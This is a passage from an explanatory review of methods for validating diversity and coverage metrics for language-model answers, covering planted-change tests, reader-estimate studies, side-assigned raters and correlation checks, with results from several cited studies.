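The test can show that one answer informs readers better than another. To validate a metric, a researcher would run the test on many answers with different scores and check whether readers make smaller errors after reading the answers that score better. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the average of 100 guesses has a standard error of 2 points, so testing 30 answers with that precision would take about 3,000 guesses. One person could supply several of them by reading about several hotels.

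The wording of a question can bias the result. Readers who are asked "How many guests complained of noise?" learn that some did, even if the summary left noise out, so an open question about what guests thought should come first. Readers can also copy a percentage from the summary without taking it in, so a question asked a day later may be more informative.

Readers' estimates would supply the P_reader term in the formula by Agrawal and colleagues. They didn't measure this term, but in their research agenda they call for new ways to measure it that go "beyond pairwise preference".

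### Can readers say what a viewpoint was?

Readers have to understand a view before they can judge how common it is. In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) tested this with 63 people, using the single question of whether animal hunting should be allowed.

Participants first wrote down their own view. A dialogue system then showed them five viewpoints from a debate website, one at a time, and asked five questions about each, such as what the reasons behind it were. After these 25 written answers, the system picked one of the five viewpoints at random. Participants had to say whether this viewpoint was for, against or neutral towards each of five concepts, including "hunter" and "outdoor activity", with a one-in-three chance of guessing each correctly.

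| The participant and the viewpoint | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Took the same side on the concept | 79 of 142 | 55.6% |
| Took opposite sides | 22 of 43 | 51.2% |
| At least one was neutral | 44 of 126 | 34.9% |
| Chance | | 33.3% |

Disagreement seems to have little effect on accuracy, since the gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. Neutrality matters more, with accuracy of only 24% when the participant was neutral and the viewpoint took a side. That could be a problem for reader-estimate tests, because most people who ask about a hotel have no opinion of it yet. But the figure is based on 45 answers, and the labels are not very reliable. When the researchers repeated the labelling for 25 of the concepts on which participants had counted as neutral, 10 labels changed.

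The study also compared two ways of choosing the five viewpoints. One rated each viewpoint on a five-step scale from strongly against to strongly for. The other recorded each viewpoint's stance on every concept. Participants saw an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of concept and stance with the second method and 11.0 with the first. Accuracy was 48.7% with the second method and 43.9% with the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the wider coverage didn't clearly improve readers' understanding.

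Tarvirdians and colleagues point out that their study could detect only large effects, and that the task may test memory as well as understanding. Some of the concepts were also odd. One was "good", and it's hard to say whether an argument about hunting is for or against "good". The task also covered only one of the five viewpoints, so participants got no credit for remembering the gist of all five. To test diversity, it would be better to ask readers to list every position they remember.

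### Removing a view on purpose

A planted-change test doesn't require readers to judge which answer is better. The researcher starts with a text whose viewpoints are known, changes it, and checks whether the metric gives the expected result. Nie and colleagues used the same principle when they assembled texts themselves and asked models to count the opinions in them.

Take the list of five viewpoints on closing bars at midnight, and an answer that gives four of them. Here is how coverage and validity should respond to four edits:

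| Edit | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| Remove one viewpoint | 60% | 100% |
| Replace one viewpoint with a rewording of another | 60% | 100% |
| Add a rewording of a viewpoint already there | 80% | 100% |
| Add a viewpoint that nobody holds | 80% | 80% |

Removing a viewpoint also makes the text shorter, so a program that only counted words would pass that test. It would probably fail if the removed viewpoint were replaced with a rewording of one that remains, because the length would stay about the same. How the score should change also depends on what the metric is for. Repeating the complaint about sleep shouldn't change a coverage score, but it should change a metric that estimates each view's share from the space it gets.

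*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) reports a large test of this kind, using summaries that had to present one side of a political dispute. Five annotators marked the passages that supported that side in 50 documents, and a language model rewrote the passages as key points. The researchers then built summaries from some of these true key points and some false ones, which they borrowed from the other side or made by reversing a true point. In one example, the source attacks Ron DeSantis's proposal for an election police squad as a threat to democracy, while the faulty summary praises it for strengthening democracy.

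This gave 370 source-summary pairs, each with known coverage and known validity (which the paper calls faithfulness). The table shows how well some existing metrics recovered these values. The last column shows how often each metric gave the higher score to the better of two summaries of the same source.

| Metric | Target | Rank correlation | Better summary chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | Coverage | 0.71 | 74% |
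| BERTScore | Coverage | 0.53 | 82% |
| ROUGE-L | Coverage | 0.47 | 78% |
| BLEURT | Coverage | 0.09 | 53% |
| Language model as judge | Validity | 0.71 | 54% |
| AlignScore | Validity | 0.65 | 77% |
| FineSurE | Validity | 0.08 | 22% |
| SummaC | Validity | −0.02 | 32% |

BLEURT, a program trained to imitate human ratings of similarity, did hardly better than chance on coverage. ROUGE-L did much better, although it is far simpler and only looks for words that two texts share in the same order. SummaC, which checks whether the source implies each statement in the summary, failed at validity, and so did FineSurE, which has a similar purpose.

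Metrics can also rank differently in the two columns of results. The judges had the highest correlations, but BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words, was better than the coverage judge at choosing between two summaries. This is probably because the coverage judge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so two summaries of the same source could easily tie, whereas BERTScore almost never ties. Ties might also explain how a metric can do worse than chance. A researcher who wants to compare two systems should therefore look at the last column first.

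A metric that passes such a test responds to omissions that someone has planted. It could still miss the omissions models actually make, which may be subtler, such as a complaint reduced to half a clause. The test also can't show whether the list of key points was complete, because the researchers used the same list to build the summaries and to score them.

### Paraphrases and scrambled words

Metrics that measure differences between texts without using a list of viewpoints need a different planted change. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested twelve such metrics on sets of four sentences. The sentences in each set used the same few words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". They described everyday scenes rather than opinions, but researchers use the same kind of metric for opinions.

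The researchers replaced some sentences in a set with paraphrases of others, which should lower the score. They also scrambled the words of each sentence. The table gives average scores for four of the metrics on sentences by GPT-4-turbo. A higher score always means more diversity.

| Set of four sentences | Word overlap (self-BLEU-3, reversed) | Word-pair entropy | Distance to nearest sentence | Vendi score |
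|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different sentences | 79.5 | 9.52 | 20.1 | 2.67 |
| Three, one of them paraphrased | 73.4 | 9.42 | 12.4 | 2.35 |
| Two, each paraphrased once | 64.2 | 9.60 | 3.1 | 2.08 |
| Two, one of them paraphrased twice | 63.3 | 9.66 | 9.5 | 2.08 |
| Four, with their words scrambled | 96.8 | 10.23 | 21.3 | 2.72 |

Word-pair entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses different pairs of neighbouring words, fails the paraphrase test because it is higher for two sentences and their paraphrases than for four different sentences. The paper says all the metrics fell as paraphrases replaced sentences, but its entropy figures contradict this. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that varied wording can't show that an answer covers the views people hold.

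The distance to the nearest sentence has a less obvious weakness. The third and fourth rows both contain two different sentences, but the score in the fourth row is three times as high. In the third row, every sentence has a near-duplicate, so every distance is small. In the fourth row, one sentence has no near-duplicate, which raises the average. By this measure, an answer that makes each of its points twice would seem to have almost no diversity, however many points it makes.

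In the last row, scrambling the words raised the scores on all four metrics. The Vendi score rose only slightly, from 2.67 to 2.72, but a good measure of diversity shouldn't rise at all when sentences turn into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should measure diversity without also measuring quality.

They also checked how often each metric agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. When they simply asked GPT-4o to choose, it picked the second set 87% of the time, whatever the order. So they had it rate each set separately from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings. Both sets in a pair were either sensible or nonsensical:

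| Metric | Sensible sets | Nonsensical sets |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (self-BLEU-3) | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Word-pair entropy | 59.2% | 65.9% |
| Vendi score | 80.2% | 81.1% |

An accuracy of 27.6% is well below chance, which means that word overlap usually ranked nonsensical sets in the opposite order from GPT-4o. This is probably because word overlap rates scrambled sentences as the most diverse, while GPT-4o had instructions not to count nonsense as diversity.

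GPT-4o's ratings are only a substitute for human judgment. Five trained people agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on 70 pairs, but all of these pairs were sensible, so nobody checked whether people would agree with it on the nonsensical ones, where the metrics differed most. The advantage of measuring meaning over measuring wording also depends on the task. When models had to explain why a statement made no sense, word overlap agreed with GPT-4o in 77.3% of cases and the Vendi score in 77.4%.

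### Rating an answer from an assigned side

Raters asked whether a text is fair to both sides may judge it by their own opinion. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, tried to avoid this by assigning each rater a side. They also worried that the order in which raters read the two views could bias their judgment.

The study used pairs of statements about a place, one from someone who felt safe or welcome there and one from someone who didn't. Each statement suggested improvements, such as more streetlights or security cameras. Claude 3 Opus wrote compromises between the two. Each of the fifty raters took either the positive or the negative side for the whole study and rated how acceptable each compromise was from that side, from 1 to 100.

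Each pair came with five proposals, of which four were compromises and the fifth was the opponent's own statement. Nobody liked the opponent's statement best, as expected if they took their roles seriously.

| Proposal | Rated highest |
|---|---|
| Opponent's statement | 0% |
| Compromise from a single prompt | 5% |
| Compromise after step-by-step reasoning | 18% |
| Compromise revised with an empathy score (first of two) | 37% |
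| Compromise revised with an empathy score (second of two) | 40% |

A separate model calculated the empathy score by estimating how close a compromise was to each side in its emotional content. The researchers wanted the two sides' scores to be equal. Raters clearly liked the revised compromises, but this doesn't prove that the balance was the reason, because revising a text several times may improve it in other ways. The researchers had another version that revised its compromises using scores the model gave itself. Including it in the rating study would have helped separate the two explanations.

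The percentages also combine ratings from both sides, which loses part of the benefit of assigning sides. Suppose raters on the satisfied side give a hotel summary 90 points and raters on the noise side give it 30, while another summary gets 60 and 58. The averages are 60 and 59, so the first summary scores slightly higher. The lower of each summary's two ratings, 30 against 58, shows that the first serves one side poorly. Reporting this minimum requires enough ratings from each side. In the compromise study, 50 raters saw five pairs each, giving 250 sets of ratings for 100 pairs of statements, or little more than one per side for each pair.

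This kind of test can show whether an answer is acceptable from several positions. But a rater who is playing a role may miss problems that someone who holds the view would notice. For example, a rater who sleeps well anywhere may not notice that a summary plays down the noise. For OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people who held each view. Neither method tests proportions well, because few raters will object that their own side got too much space.

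### Agreement with similar metrics, separation from others

If two metrics measure the same thing, they should mostly rank the same answers in the same order. A diversity metric should also differ from measures of other things, such as length, relevance and political neutrality. Psychologists test both requirements with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations in which several methods measure each of several traits. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to language models. They split any observed difference into three parts:

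observed = trait + method + error.

The trait is what the researcher wants to know about, and the method part is whatever comes from the way of measuring it.

The comparison of twelve metrics contains a good example of why the method matters. Zhang and colleagues used kappa to measure how well two metrics agreed on which set was more diverse. Here are four of the results for all pairs of sets:

| Metrics compared | What they share | Kappa |
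|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and Vendi score from words | Word sequences | 0.73 |
| Mean distance and Vendi score from embeddings | Embeddings | 0.83 |
| Vendi score from words and from embeddings | The formula | 0.07 |
| Vendi score from embeddings and GPT-4o's ratings | Neither | 0.57 |

The same formula gives almost unrelated results with words and with embeddings, but two different formulas agree closely when they use the same input. So a rise in three embedding metrics is little more evidence than a rise in one. The last row is stronger evidence because its two methods have less in common.

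Checking for separation is just as important. The score in DebateQA, the set of debatable questions that Xu and colleagues collected, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the length of the answers. A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for length:

r = (r_mh − r_ml · r_hl) / √((1 − r_ml²)(1 − r_hl²)),

where m is the metric, h the human ratings and l the length. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings and 0.9 with length, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.85 with length. The partial correlation is then only 0.15. This doesn't necessarily mean that the metric is bad, since covering more views takes more words. Planted changes that leave the length alone can help to settle the question.

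The planted summaries of Ri and colleagues can also test whether a metric separates coverage from validity. The coverage version of BERTScore had a correlation of −0.03 with validity, so false points barely affected it. The coverage scores from the language model judge had a correlation of 0.39 with validity. Some correlation is natural because adding a true point raises both coverage and validity. But the judge may also have lowered its scores for false points, which it was instructed to ignore.

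Sakhawat and colleagues treat the negative correlation between coverage and neutrality in OvertonBench as proof that covering several views isn't the same as giving a safe, centrist answer. The distinction makes sense, but seven models are too few to prove it. Their own scheme also lists only one metric for coverage, compared with five for the instability of a model's answers, each using a different method. With only one metric, it's impossible to tell how much of a coverage score comes from the trait being measured and how much from the method.

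These checks can fail if all the metrics share an error. Several coverage metrics that use lists from the same website would agree with one another and miss the same views.

### What PluralEval's reviewers asked for

It can be hard to show that people find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. In the published peer reviews of Mundada and colleagues' paper on PluralEval, which checks answers against viewpoints from Reddit threads, one reviewer objected that the paper didn't show this. The area chair, who summarised the reviews, asked for evidence of it, perhaps from a small human study.

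Mundada and colleagues replied in February 2026 that the score itself uses standard formulas, and that the list of viewpoints was what needed checking. They had asked annotators to check that list, and the annotators preferred the team's way of grouping opinions to a competing one 65.5% of the time. The team also reported the 80% agreement between people and the program that matches answers to the list. Both checks cover only parts of the method. The team left a study of the whole score to future work, arguing that it would be difficult because annotators would have to know every view in the crowd before they could judge how many an answer covered. The abstract of their final paper, published in July 2026, doesn't mention such a study.

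Annotators could read the Reddit thread before judging an answer, at least when the thread is short. Or the researchers could ask people who commented in similar discussions whether an answer includes their own view, which they can judge without a complete list of viewpoints. It would take even less work to delete one known viewpoint from an answer and replace it with a rewording of another already in the answer. The PluralEval score should then fall, but it might not, because the matching program tends to accept opinions that are merely on the same topic.
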